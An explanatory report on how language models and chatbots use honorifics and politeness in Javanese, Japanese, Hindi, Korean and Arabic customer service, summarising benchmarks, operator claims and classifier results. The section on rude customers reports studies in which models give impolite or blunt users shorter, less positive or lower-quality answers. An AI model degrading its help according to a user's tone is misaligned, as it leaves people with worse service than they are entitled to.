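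Javanese speakers change much of their vocabulary instead. Casual speech is called ngoko and formal speech krama, and each has a more respectful variety, ngoko alus and krama alus. *Do Language Models Understand Honorific Systems in Javanese?* (Farhansyah, Darmawan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a woman who is going to buy sugar. In ngoko this is *arep tuku gula*, and in krama it is *badhe tumbas gendhis*, with no words in common. In krama alus, *tumbas* becomes *mundhut*, a verb that honours the buyer. According to *LoraxBench* (2025), a set of tests in 20 Indonesian languages, people use the formal register with parents, bosses and sometimes strangers, and using the wrong register can seem impolite or awkward.

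A chatbot can be formal and still show respect to the wrong person. In Japanese, a shop uses the honorific verb *osshaimashita* for something a customer said and the humble verb *mōshimashita* for something a colleague said. Both are formal, but a chatbot that swapped them would humble the customer and honour the shop.

### Recognizing and choosing a level

Farhansyah and colleagues built the most detailed of these tests, named Unggah-Ungguh after the Javanese term for speech etiquette. They collected 4,024 sentences, mostly from a dictionary that gives the level of each example, and asked models to name each sentence's level. GPT-4o was right 53.5% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.7%. A simple program that looked words up in a list scored 88.4%, and a small Javanese model trained on part of the collection scored 95.7%. The levels are therefore not especially subtle, and the large models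 mainly seem to lack the vocabulary.

The researchers conclude that models are biased towards ngoko, probably because ngoko dominates the Javanese text available for training. Their own figures support this only in part. They report precision (the share of a model's labels that are correct) and recall (the share of sentences at a level that the model finds), which is enough to work out how often a model used each label:

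times used = sentences at that level × recall / precision

For GPT-4o and krama alus this gives 601 × 0.824 / 0.299, or about 1,660. The table compares the real distribution with the labels of three models, rounded to the nearest ten. Sailor2 is a smaller model for Southeast Asian languages.

| | Ngoko | Ngoko alus | Krama | Krama alus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual sentences | 1,419 | 590 | 1,414 | 601 |
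| GPT-4o | 1,660 | 0 | 690 | 1,660 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,260 | 970 | 210 | 1,580 |
| Sailor2 8B | 3,560 | 40 | 310 | 100 |

Sailor2 labels nearly every sentence ngoko, but GPT-4o and Gemini put about 40% of the sentences at the top level, where only 15% belonged. They apparently detect that krama is respectful but rank it too high.

The models behaved differently when they had to write. Farhansyah and colleagues described 160 situations, such as a student talking to a teacher, and asked seven models to write one line for each speaker. A classifier they had trained then checked each line's speech level. The models used the right level for the first speaker in 41% to 49% of cases and for the second in 55% to 60%. They wrote mostly in ngoko, which may explain the second speaker's higher score, because a teacher answering a student can properly use ngoko. Adding guidelines for each level to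 the prompt made little difference. GPT-4o's score went from 43.1% to 42.5% for the first speaker and stayed at 60.0% for the second.

For a business, this error is the worse one because its chatbot would be talking down to customers. Making a casual draft more polite may not help either. When GPT-4o rewrote ngoko sentences as ngoko alus, the results were less similar to the correct versions than the unchanged originals were (23.7 against 30.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping wording). It did improve sentences when making the larger change from ngoko to krama, scoring 22.9 against 10.1 for the unchanged originals.

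The results for Japanese are more encouraging, but they come from a much smaller test. Braun tested TinySwallow-1.5B, a Japanese model small enough to run on a phone, on 56 items about honorifics. Each item has two versions of a scene, which differ only in who is speaking to whom, and two possible continuations. Braun measured the probability the model assigned to each continuation and corrected for length. In 93% of the items, the more probable continuation changed when the relationship changed. The model is evidently sensitive to rank, but a change does not guarantee that the more probable continuation is the correct one. Braun also wrote the items himself.

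Braun also tested verbs such as *ageru* and *kureru*, which both mean "give" but differ in whose point of view the speaker takes. The preference changed in 79% of those items. For indirect refusals, such as trailing off after *chotto* ("it's a little..."), the figure was only 43%, but Braun attributes this to items that did not separate politeness from length.

Writing a whole message is harder than choosing between two endings. *Evaluating Social Intelligence in LLMs via Japanese Honorifics in Email Generation* (Liu, Ishigaki and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of Japanese emails covering six relationships of social status, and a score for how well a model's honorifics fit the relationship. The paper's conclusion is that current models still miss cultural nuances. Part of the difficulty is that an English instruction may not mention the relationship. In *Designing LLMs for cultural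 sensitivity* (2025), an experiment with GPT-4.5, one prompt only asks for a Japanese translation of an email, while others explain that an American subordinate is writing to a Japanese supervisor. A human translator given only the first prompt would probably ask who the recipient was.

For Hindi, the best evidence concerns people who are spoken about. "She is a doctor" can be respectful (*ve chikitsak hain*) or plain (*vaha chikitsak hai*), and a chatbot must choose between such forms whenever it mentions a courier or another account holder. In *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings*, Mukherjee, Mehta and colleagues (2025) examined 10,000 Hindi and 10,000 Bengali Wikipedia articles and found honorifics in 77.9% of the Hindi articles and 86.6% of the Bengali ones. One passage of the paper swaps these figures, but the separate results for men and women fit the order given here. The researchers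 then had six models write about similar subjects, either directly in Hindi or Bengali or by translating their own English text.

When GPT-4o translated from English into Hindi and knew the subject's name, it used honorifics in 56.1% of cases, about 22 percentage points below the rate in Hindi Wikipedia. That isn't an error rate, because the subjects included animals and notorious criminals, and native speakers disagreed about which form to use. The drop makes sense because the English draft doesn't indicate which form to use, so the model has to choose while translating. Mukherjee and colleagues leave the words for "you" (*tu*, *tum* and *aap*) to later research, so their results don't show how a model would address a Hindi-speaking customer.

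### Keeping to one level in Korean

An operator can avoid some of this uncertainty by naming a level in the system prompt. *LoCar* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models obey such an instruction. The researchers, from the Korean university KAIST and the carmaker BMW, gave 11 models questions for an in-car assistant and told them to answer in *hae*, *haeyo* or *hapsyo*. An answer failed if even one sentence was at another level. The table gives the pass rates for seven of the models.

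| | *Hapsyo* | *Haeyo* | *Hae* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82% | 86% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 71% | 81% | 99% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49% | 83% | 96% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 20% | 72% |
| EXAONE 4.0.1 32B (Korean) | 77% | 34% | 82% |
| Solar Pro 3 (Korean) | 79% | 20% | 65% |
| HCX-007 (Korean) | 24% | 22% | 75% |

Across all 11 models, the scores average 65% for *hapsyo*, 47% for *haeyo* and 85% for *hae*. (Jeong and colleagues print slightly higher averages, which don't match the individual scores they report.) The models score highest on *hae*, the one level that few businesses would use with customers. The five Korean models averaged only 27% on *haeyo*, against 64% for the six others. As with the Persian model Dorna, being built for the language did not guarantee better handling of politeness, though some of the Korean models are also fairly small.

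The usual mistake was to mix *haeyo* with *hapsyo*. Both are polite, and Korean shop staff often switch between them in the same conversation, so many failed answers would probably not have offended anyone. Other language models, used as judges, also had trouble with the distinction and agreed with human labels only 69% of the time on average. The researchers then added a simple check of sentence endings, which raised agreement to 94%. An operator could run the same check on its chatbot's replies before sending them.

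Jeong and colleagues told the models which level to use, so the test measures whether models can follow that instruction, not whether they can judge which level suits the situation. The results also show that naming a level in the system prompt is not enough to ensure that a model uses it. GPT-5.1, from November 2025, was the newest OpenAI model they tested, and it still failed to use *hapsyo* in more than a quarter of its answers.

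### One polite level for everyone

A chatbot can choose the wrong level for the person it is talking to, or it can use the same formal level with everyone. The evidence mostly shows the first problem. The Javanese dialogues drifted towards casual speech, and Braun's model changed its preference with the relationship. In Korean, Solar and EXAONE did far better at *hapsyo* than at *haeyo*, which suggests that they lean formal, but Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the reverse. None of these tests records which level a model picks when an unknown customer asks a routine question, so they could easily miss a habit of formality.

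It might not be a bad habit. Suppose a share *q* of customers would prefer casual speech, that stiffness does harm *s* to each of them, and that overfamiliarity does harm *r* to each of the others. A formal default then does less harm as long as

q × s < (1 − q) × r

Most people would probably agree that a bank does more damage by calling a customer *tu* than by calling a teenager *aap*. If, to take an invented figure, overfamiliarity is five times as harmful as stiffness, formality is the better choice unless more than five in six customers want casual speech. Human staff who don't know a customer's age or position usually start formally for the same reason. If Ide is right that honorifics also display the speaker's dignity, the formal level suits the company whoever the customer is.

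A fixed level also treats people equally. Mukherjee and colleagues found honorifics in about 82% of Hindi Wikipedia articles about men but only 68% of those about women (4.52 and 2.12 articles with honorifics for every one without). A chatbot that learned from such text and adjusted its level to each customer might well address women less respectfully. Addressing every customer as *aap* prevents this.

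The main objection is that formality creates distance. Jeong and colleagues describe *haeyo* as a common default for AI assistants because it sounds friendly as well as respectful, and consider *hapsyo* more suitable for greetings, safety alerts and formal reports. A music app that uses the formal language of a government ministry may put off the customers it most wants. Excessive politeness can even seem insulting, which in Japanese is called *ingin-burei*, or rudeness through too much courtesy. Many younger Javanese speakers are not at ease in krama and might struggle to understand a reply in krama alus. An operator could switch to Indonesian, which has no comparable levels, but it would then no longer be serving them in Javanese.

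A formal default also fails when the chatbot drafts messages for customers to send. A customer writing to a younger brother doesn't want the message in *hapsyo*, and an email to a client needs different verbs from an email to a colleague.

These objections are stronger against using the highest level everywhere than against having a default. For a company's own replies, an everyday polite level (*haeyo*, *aap*, or the *desu* and *masu* forms with the usual shop phrases) seems the best starting point, as long as the chatbot becomes less formal when a customer asks. The choice is less clear for Javanese, because people agree less on what a stranger should expect.

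### Repairing a broken norm

Whatever its default, a chatbot will sometimes use the wrong level of respect and have to recover. Hong, Choi and Kim (2025), in *NormGenesis*, created training dialogues for this purpose in American English, Chinese and Korean. In the "violation-to-resolution" dialogues, a speaker breaks a social norm, someone notices, and the speakers put things right. In the other two types, speakers simply follow a norm or break it. The dataset has 1,200 dialogues of each type in each language, 10,800 in all, covering twelve kinds of norm, such as apologies, requests, criticism and respect.

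To write each dialogue, GPT-4.1 first described a situation, including the speakers' relationship and the expected level of formality. It then revised the description using similar examples that experts had corrected, and finally wrote the conversation. The researchers added the revision step because the Korean and Chinese drafts often had the wrong tone or honorifics, while the English ones were generally fluent.

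In one Korean example of what the researchers were aiming for, Jihoon doesn't apologize outright after an awkward incident but admits to his friend Seoyeon that he was worried he had spoiled the mood. She taps him on the shoulder and says it has happened to her too. In a dialogue produced with an earlier method, the friend says, "Next time, let's be more careful," which the researchers find too moralizing between friends.

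Hong and colleagues report that models trained on their data handled sensitive situations better than models trained on earlier collections. The evidence is weakest for Korean, which has the most complicated honorifics of the three languages. They compared the trained models on everyday conversations only in English and Chinese, and the Korean evaluation relied on ratings of the dialogues themselves by GPT-4o and four graduate students. A language model wrote many of the Korean norms from answers to an international survey of values, although native speakers or cultural experts checked them.

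The example also shows why a company would need different data. Seoyeon can reassure Jihoon by saying she has done the same, because they are equals. A chatbot that has addressed a 70-year-old customer in *hae* can't expect the customer to laugh it off, and would do better to apologize briefly and switch to a more polite level.

### Whether a rude customer gets a worse answer

Customers also choose a level of respect, and it affects how models answer. *The Honorific Effect* (2024) tested six models by asking them in Japanese to explain the conservation of momentum, using 14 honorific forms. The form of the question affected the quality and consistency of the explanations as well as their formality. A customer who types in plain Japanese to save time could therefore get a different explanation from one who uses *desu* and *masu*.

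Most research has looked at rudeness instead. Yin and colleagues (2024) tested polite and impolite prompts in English, Chinese and Japanese on models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation. Rude prompts often worsened performance, but the most polite prompts didn't always work best, and the best level of politeness differed between languages. Later results have been inconsistent. Van Duijn and colleagues contrast the Yin study with one by Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in which GPT-4o did slightly better with rude prompts.

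Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*, tested the question on a larger scale. They wrote 1,500 prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish, called PLUM, in five tones: warm, deferential, blunt, and two kinds of rude, one attacking the listener's wish for approval and the other the listener's wish for freedom. They gave each prompt to five models after a polite conversation, after a rude one and with no prior conversation, then scored the 22,500 answers on eight qualities, such as clarity, depth and conciseness.

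Polite prompts raised the average score by up to 11%, and rude ones lowered it. Courteous and direct prompts scored highest in English, deferential and indirect ones in Hindi, and assertive ones in Spanish. Of the five models tested (Llama 3, GPT-4o mini, Gemini Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek Chat), Llama 3 was the most sensitive, with a range of 11.5% between tones, while GPT-4o mini was more robust to hostile prompts.

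These effects are modest, and 11% is the largest gain, not the typical one. The scores are also weak evidence of whether an answer was correct. One of the eight qualities is toxicity, so a model that replies rudely to a rude user loses points even if its facts are right. The prompts were questions about subjects like science and history, whereas a customer with a complaint needs the right refund more than a deep or readable answer.

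The Hindi result still matters for customer service. If models answer deferential Hindi best, direct customers are at a slight disadvantage, and people with a complaint are often direct. Findings from other research that Mehta and colleagues review differ on how the answers are worse. Quan and Chen found that ChatGPT gave impolite users shorter and less positive answers, but Elsweiler and colleagues simulated 18,000 conversations about cooking and found that impolite users got wordy, less efficient answers.

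Customers also tend to become less polite as a conversation goes on. Mehta and colleagues also describe an experiment with 1,684 people in which Lazebnik and colleagues found that politeness faded faster when people talked to an AI than when they talked to each other. The customers who write most bluntly may therefore be those whose problem the chatbot has already failed to solve.

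## Arabic customer service in dialect and in standard Arabic

Arabic has no fixed set of speech levels like Korean's, so a service chatbot has to show respect through several choices: Modern Standard Arabic or a dialect, a masculine or feminine "you", a title or a kinship term, how much religious language to use, and how long to greet the customer before getting to business.

Suppose that Maryam, a customer in Kuwait, complains that her phone company has charged her twice. The two replies below are invented.

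| | MSA | Kuwaiti dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting | *Azizati al-amila* ("Dear customer") | *Hala wallah, ukhti Maryam* ("Welcome, my sister Maryam") |
| Apology | *Na'tadhir an al-khata' fi al-fatura* ("We apologize for the error in the bill") | *Haggich alayna* ("Your right is upon us") |
| Remedy | *Sanu'id al-mablagh ila hisabiki khilal usbu'* ("We will return the amount to your account within a week") | *Flusich rah tirja' lich khilal usbu', inshallah* ("Your money will come back to you within a week, God willing") |
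| Closing | *Shukran li-tawasuliki ma'ana* ("Thank you for contacting us") | *Allah yihfadhich* ("God keep you") |

Maryam would probably find the MSA reply formal and impersonal, while the Kuwaiti one would sound like an employee taking her side. She might like that, or find it odd from a machine. A Saudi customer would understand the Kuwaiti reply but notice that the dialect was Kuwaiti.

The *-ich* in *haggich* and *flusich* marks Maryam as a woman. Kuwaitis usually write it with its own letter, so a bot that guessed the gender wrong would show its mistake in almost every line. A wrong guess is less visible in written MSA, because *hisabiki* ("your account", to a woman) and *hisabika* (to a man) differ only in a short vowel that people rarely write, though a voice assistant has to pronounce it. Many companies avoid choosing a gender by using the plural *hisabikum*, which also sounds respectful.

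"My sister" softens the apology without being too intimate. *A Socio-Pragmatic Analysis of Apology Strategies*, a study of Algerian students, gives similar examples, *smahli khuya* ("sorry, brother") and *smahili khti* ("sorry, sister"), and describes the kinship terms as a way to restore closeness. *Ustadha*, roughly "Ms" but literally "teacher", would be more distant than "my sister". People in the Gulf also address parents by the name of a child, usually the eldest son, as in *Umm Khalid* ("mother of Khalid"), but a bot rarely has that name.

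*Inshallah* is a normal part of any statement about the future, and a religious customer may find a promise without it presumptuous. But people also use it to avoid committing themselves, so a customer whose refund is already late may take it as a sign of more delay. Giving a firm date as well reduces that risk.

The right amount of ceremony is harder to determine. The Arabic company replies that Aldossary and Mahzari analysed averaged nearly four moves each, so a reply with a greeting, an apology, a remedy and a closing would be about the usual length.

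### What operators say about their assistants

Dialect chatbots are older than the current language models. The Egyptian bank CIB introduced Zaki in 2019. Euromoney's *A shift in digital service enhancements*, which the bank sponsored, calls it the first Egyptian bank chatbot to support colloquial Arabic as well as English. In November 2020, Abu Dhabi Islamic Bank launched a WhatsApp assistant that understands and answers in Emirati dialect, classical Arabic and English, according to *ADIB enhances customer experience by launching its new chatbot* (Corneille, 2020). Chatbots of that period mostly selected replies that staff had written in advance, so writing them in good dialect took little more than a good copywriter.

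Newer assistants generate more of their own wording, and several Gulf companies advertise their dialect. In Kuwait, Warba Bank's Bdr AI takes spoken or typed instructions in Kuwaiti dialect or English and can transfer money once the customer confirms on screen (Middle East AI News, *Warba Bank launches voice AI banking assistant*). Zain Bahrain sells other organizations a voice agent that speaks Bahraini dialect and comes with a choice of personas, according to the company's announcement (The Daily Tribune, *Zain Bahrain's OneCX launches new generation of AI-powered voice agent*). stc Bahrain is building a contact-centre system called Bayan for Bahraini and wider Gulf Arabic. The company's target is to resolve up to 70% of routine contacts without a human (MEA Tech Watch, *stc Bahrain launches Arabic-first Bayan digital contact centre*, 2026). The rollout begins in the last quarter of 2026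 and continues through 2027.

Other operators are vaguer about which kind of Arabic their bots use. The Egyptian bank ABK-Egypt says only that its bot answers in "English or Arabic". Zain Iraq gave its Messenger bot a local-sounding name, Abu Elzooz, but doesn't mention dialect in its announcement.

Asiacell, another Iraqi telecom company, developed its assistant LAILA locally and supplied it with more than 500,000 questions and answers from two years of customer records. In Telecom Review's *Asiacell excels in digital customer experience with transformative AI solution*, the company's chief commercial officer, Chra Hussain, says the share of contacts handled by the bot rose from 4–6% to about 40–47%. This share reflects how much customers use LAILA, or how often the company sends them to it, but not whether they find it courteous. Hussain also says LAILA's replies pass through a harmful-content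 filter from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. An Iraqi team may therefore have decided how LAILA speaks to customers, but an American provider's filter can still block its replies.

Choosing a dialect such as Egyptian Arabic still leaves a choice among regional varieties. "In Egypt, we don't have one Egyptian dialect," says Mahmoud Gomaa, co-founder of the Egyptian chatbot company DXwand, in Business Monthly's *AI Learned English First. Now It's Time for Arabic*. He notes that people in Alexandria and Cairo use terms differently.

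All of these are banks or telecom companies, and most of the information comes from the companies themselves. None appears to have published transcripts, error rates by dialect or a comparison of customers' reactions to dialect and MSA. People outside the companies don't know how often these assistants get a customer's gender wrong or switch into MSA halfway through a complaint.

### Whether models can write the dialect they are asked for

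The most thorough test of the underlying models is ArabCulture-Dialogue, a benchmark from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (Al Kautsar, Almheiri et al., 2026) describes how it was built from an existing set of questions about customs in 13 Arab countries. A GPT model drafted a short MSA conversation for each question. Then 26 native speakers, two from each country, corrected the drafts and rewrote them in their own dialects. The benchmark has 3,471 conversations on subjects such as weddings, food and parenting, each with an MSA version and a dialect version of about six turns.

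In the first task, the model reads a conversation and picks the culturally appropriate next line from three options. Guessing would score 33.3%. The researchers ran this test with and without telling the model the region and country. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the twelve models.

| | MSA, no location | MSA, country and region named | Dialect, no location | Dialect, country and region named |
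|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.3 | 95.3 | 94.8 | 94.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.2 | 95.0 | 93.9 | 93.9 |
| Hala 9B | 77.9 | 82.0 | 73.3 | 76.3 |
| Jais 7B | 55.4 | 53.1 | 49.8 | 46.9 |
| ALLaM 7B | 41.8 | 50.6 | 39.8 | 47.1 |
| Fanar 9B | 39.1 | 61.8 | 35.0 | 53.4 |

The last four are small models built for Arabic. Middle East AI News' *MBZUAI builds first cultural benchmark for Arabic AI* reported that the knowledge is already in the models and often needs only "a small nudge", such as the name of the country. That fits Fanar, which gained 22.7 points in MSA and 18.4 in dialect, but not Jais, which got slightly worse. It also doesn't fit GPT-5 or Gemini, which gained about one point in MSA and nothing in dialect. They were already close to the maximum, and the dialect itself usually indicates the country.

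Fanar's gain may have another explanation. Without a location, it scored barely better than guessing, and the researchers warn that such low scores may reflect factors other than cultural reasoning. For example, the instructions were in English, and the extra line may have helped a small model understand the task.

Writing the next reply in a named country's dialect is harder for a service bot. GPT-5 scored the quality of each reply, giving its own 0.956 out of 1 and Gemini's 0.924. But GlotLID, a language-identification program, recognized the requested country's dialect in only 45.4% of GPT-5's replies, 50.5% of Gemini's, 36.3% of ALLaM's and 3.8% of Fanar's. Three multilingual models improved only a little after training on the benchmark's conversations, the best of them from 16.4% to 17.0%.

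Neither measure is very reliable. When GPT-5 judged translations from MSA into dialect, it gave its own translations an average of 4.53 out of 5 and those by native speakers 3.86. The researchers concede that the human translations sometimes read like translations, but GPT-5 may also favour its own style. GlotLID probably underrates the models. When they had to write MSA, it recognized only 71.8% of GPT-5's replies as MSA, although GPT-5 writes MSA well. A single line of Kuwaiti may also be indistinguishable from Bahraini. Local customers would therefore probably accept more than half of the replies as their own dialect, but nobody has tested this with them.

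Models tend to answer in MSA when nobody names a dialect. *AL-QASIDA* (2024) includes a conversation in which an Egyptian user greets GPT-4o with the equivalent of "What's up man, how are you?" The model replies in formal Arabic, thanking the user for asking and explaining that it is "engaging in assistance here". When the user asks for Egyptian, the model agrees but still writes formally, and the user has to ask again.

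A model built for Arabic can do the same. *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B* (2025) tested a larger version of ALLaM through HUMAIN Chat, a Saudi chat app. The model usually understood dialect but tended to reply in MSA or a formal mixture. When someone asked in the Najdi dialect of central Saudi Arabia about the weather in Riyadh, it gave the facts in English. The model still received perfect scores for dialect fidelity in Najdi, Hijazi and Egyptian, which is hard to reconcile with these examples.

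*Arabic Chatbot Technologies in Education* (2025) found ten Arabic educational chatbots, only one of which used a spoken dialect.

### What customers prefer

The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from Jordan. Hmoud, Shishan and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of Arabic language type on banking chatbots adoption*, made two versions of a mock-up bank chatbot, one in MSA and one in Jordanian dialect, and collected answers from 429 people in two groups. They used a standard model of why people adopt a technology, which treats the intention to use it as a weighted sum:

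intention = b₁ × usefulness + b₂ × ease + b₃ × social influence + …

Each *b*, estimated from the answers, shows how strongly that opinion is associated with wanting to use the chatbot. Ease of use mattered only in the dialect group. Expected usefulness made no difference in either group, which is surprising for a bank's chatbot.

The weight on ease of use does not show that people preferred dialect. Within the dialect group, people who found the chatbot easy were keener to use it than those who found it hard, but the group as a whole could still have been less keen than the MSA group. People judging a mock-up also have no money at stake. A customer disputing a real charge might want the formality of MSA, or might want even more than they did to feel that someone local is listening.

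*Politeness Strategies in AI Customer Service Communication* (Mahdi, 2025) reports much stronger results from Iraq, but they deserve little weight. The study covers 800 customer service exchanges from January to June 2024 at six large Iraqi providers in telecoms, banking and online retail. Half of the exchanges were automated and half were with human agents. Four bilingual analysts labelled the politeness strategies, then 400 Iraqi adults rated replies from 40 of the exchanges on a seven-point scale. The human replies scored 5.82 for courtesy and the automated ones 4.31. Human agents used kinship terms in 78.9% of cases and religious expressions in 65.4%, while the automated systems used them in 12.3% and 8.7%. Respondents often called the automated courtesy "foreign" or "impersonal".

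The direction of these results is plausible, but the paper has serious faults. The shares of the four politeness strategies among human agents add up to 105.8%. An editor's or reviewer's note asking for a confusing figure to be explained is still in the results. Mahdi also gives the size of the courtesy difference, measured against the spread of the ratings, as 1.12. The means and spreads in the paper, assuming groups of equal size, give

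(5.82 − 4.31) / 1.02 ≈ 1.48

The paper cites Zhao and Hawkins for a finding about "local authorities" and "negative-policing strategies", apparently garbled versions of "language models" and "negative politeness strategies".

The study's design would limit its conclusions even if its figures were right. Participants correctly identified the source of the replies 98% of the time, so the ratings may partly reflect what Iraqis think of machines. Mahdi names no company or system and quotes no automated reply. Almost a quarter of the automated answers also failed to address the customer's question, and Mahdi attributes the gap in trust to relevance. Adding phrases such as *inshallah* would not make those answers relevant. The study gives reason to test whether Iraqis miss kinship terms and blessings in automated service, but its percentages are not reliable enough to reuse.

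A live test would be simple. An operator could assign customers at random to dialect or MSA, keep the content the same, and compare how many problems it resolves without a human. A common rule of thumb for the number of customers needed in each group is

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

where *p* is the usual success rate and *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting. If the bot normally resolves 80% of problems and a change of three percentage points would matter, each group needs about 2,850 customers. Asiacell has 18.6 million.

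### Apologizing, refusing and correcting

Most research on Arabic apologies studies people rather than chatbots. For *A Pragmatic Comparison of Apologies in English and Arabic*, Muhammed (2026) asked speakers of each language to write what they would say in set situations. The two groups used the same basic strategies, but the English apologies were short and direct, while the Arabic ones were more elaborate. A chatbot that translates an English apology into Arabic may therefore sound curt even if it includes everything necessary. However, written answers to imagined situations tend to show what people think they should say, and a real agent with many complaints waiting may be briefer.

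The difference is sharper in refusals. In *Refusal Strategies by Young Jordanian Speakers in Arabic and English*, al Huneety, Alshdaifat and colleagues collected refusals from 43 speakers of Jordanian Arabic. Of the strategies these speakers used, 7% were direct, 57% were indirect and 36% were additions that soften a refusal. Jordanian learners refusing in English used direct strategies more often, at 13%. In *Refusal Strategies in Emirati Arabic*, Rabab'ah, Alghazo and El-Dakhs (2025) found that directness also varied with the relationship, and that Emiratis were least direct when refusing their mothers.

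Language models are much blunter. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which was not a study of Arabic, 90% of model refusals were explicit. None of the models hedged, about half apologized little or not at all, and only 3% of refusals began with an explanation. These figures don't apply directly to a bank's chatbot, because refusing a request as unacceptable is different from declining a late refund. Still, a model that kept this style in Arabic would refuse in a way that few of the Jordanians did.

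A bot that copied the Jordanians exactly could also mislead customers. If Maryam asks for a refund after the deadline and the bot says it wishes it could help and will see what is possible, she may wait a month for money that isn't coming. The bot should probably state the decision explicitly but soften it as Arabic speakers do, with regret and a reason first and an alternative afterwards.

Very little research examines how chatbots handle this in Arabic. *Communication Errors in Human–Chatbot Interactions* (Al-Otaibi, Alotaibi and Alsalmi, 2025) reports 102 errors in ChatGPT-3.5's replies to six requests for help from an Arabic mental health forum. Most were grammatical errors or repetitions, but some were ignored questions or what the paper calls "lacking sociality". The sample is tiny and the model is long out of date. The paper also describes a survey of 210 counselling students in Jordan,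 68.1% of whom agreed that ChatGPT's answers did not suit Arab society and customs. That opinion is as much about the content of the advice as its wording.

Correction seems to be the least studied of the three. Suppose Maryam is mistaken and the second charge was for calls she made abroad. The bot has to tell her so without suggesting that she is careless or dishonest. It could say that she is wrong, that "there may be a misunderstanding", or that the company should have labelled the charge more clearly. The last option puts some of the blame on the company, which protects her face but may also strengthen her claim to a refund. Arabic-speaking agents make this judgment many times a day, and a company could learn from its call records which wording leads customers to accept the charge.

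## Telling courtesy from insult in Arabic messages

Even a few words of Arabic can be hard for a model to classify by politeness. If a customer whose parcel is late writes *Allah yihdikum* ("God guide you") to the shop, the customer may be wishing the staff well but is more likely reproaching them.

*ADAB*, whose title is also an Arabic word for good manners, presents the first large collection of Arabic texts for testing the ability to tell courtesy from insult. Eight researchers, seven at Saudi institutions and one at a Moroccan university, gathered 10,000 texts, a quarter each from YouTube comments, posts on X, reviews of the clothing retailer Shein and reviews of a mobile banking app. The texts average 14 words. Two linguists labelled every text polite, neutral or impolite.

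The linguists labelled a text polite only if the writer clearly tried to be kind. They counted a plain verdict such as "the app is bad" as neutral, and needlessly harsh criticism as impolite. Under these rules, about 71% of the texts are neutral, 19% polite and 10% impolite.

### Sixteen categories and two kinds of prayer

The linguists used 16 categories as a guide. Seven are polite: appreciation or love, asking permission, congratulations, greetings, hospitality, thanks and respect. Eight are impolite: accusation, harsh criticism, discrimination, disparagement, insult, demeaning sarcasm, threats and verbal violence. The researchers drew partly on Western theories of politeness and partly on classical Arabic ideas of gentle speech, rooted in the Quran and the traditions of the Prophet.

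Accusation is an awkward category for customer service because even a calm complaint can be an accusation, as when Maryam tells her phone company that it has charged her twice. *A pragmatic study of the X complaints and responses to complaints* found significantly more disapproval and accusation among British Airways' Western customers than among Saudi Airlines' Arab customers. A company that used these categories to judge both groups might rate the Westerners as ruder even if they had equally good reason to complain.

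The sixteenth category, prayers, can be polite or impolite. Arabic speakers distinguish *du'a' lak*, a prayer for someone, from *du'a' alayk*, a prayer against someone, but the two often share the same grammar. *Allah yihfadhak* means "God keep you", while *Allah yakhdhak* means "God take you", or "drop dead". A program that treated every mention of God as a sign of courtesy would misread the second. *Allah yihdikum* is even harder to classify because it can be either kind of prayer, and only the tone and situation show which. The full title of *Les formules de politesse à valeur votive* (2020), a study of such wishes in spoken Jordanian Arabic, describes them as ranging from reassuring to threatening.

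Other religious phrases are just as flexible. Studies reviewed in *The pragmatic functions of religious expressions in Najdi Arabic* found that Jordanians use *inshallah* to give directions and express feelings as well as to make commitments. They use *mashallah* ("what God has willed") to protect someone from the evil eye and to give compliments. According to *Speech Act of Invocation in Iraqi Arabic*, using the wrong expression or tone may affect a relationship.

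### How the classifiers scored

The researchers compared 40 set-ups. Twelve were traditional programs that used word counts or fixed numerical representations of words. Ten were fairly small language models fine-tuned on the linguists' labels. The other 18 were runs of six general-purpose language models, with at most three labelled examples in the prompt.

The main measure is macro-F1. For each label, the F1 score combines precision and recall:

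F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the three F1 scores, so the rare impolite texts count for as much as the common neutral ones.

MARBERT, a model pre-trained on Arabic social media posts, many of them in dialect, scored highest at 0.86. The ten fine-tuned models averaged 0.79, the traditional programs 0.65, and the general-purpose models a reported 0.56. Impolite texts were the hardest for the leading models. MARBERT's F1 score was 0.94 on neutral texts but 0.81 on impolite ones, where the next four models scored between 0.71 and 0.74.

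The general-purpose models had these macro-F1 scores:

| | No examples | One example | Three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| GPT OSS 20B | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4 mini | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| ALLaM 7B | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| Fanar 9B | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.29 |

MARBERT had a large advantage in this comparison because it was trained on thousands of texts labelled by the same two linguists whose labels it was tested against. The best traditional program, which had the same training and worked from word counts, scored 0.71, the same as Claude's best run. The general-purpose models all date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what current ones can do.

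The same researchers ran a competition called AdabEval in May 2026 at OSACT, a workshop on Arabic language tools, and another team got a similar result there with MARBERT. Zwawi and Wu (2026), in *SHU at AdabEval 2026*, fine-tuned the model and scored 0.85 on the three labels. They scored only 0.55 on a second task, naming the categories present in each text, even though the competition used nine categories instead of sixteen.

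Overlap between the categories may explain part of that gap. One of the organizers' sample texts, a YouTube comment, ends with *jazakum Allah khayr al-jaza'* ("may God give you the best of rewards"). They label the phrase as thanks, although prayers are a separate category. People do say it to thank each other, but a model could just as reasonably label it a prayer.

### Scores that match answering "neutral" every time

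Claude's jump from 0.29 to 0.71 looks like a dramatic lesson from two extra examples. The arithmetic suggests that something else happened.

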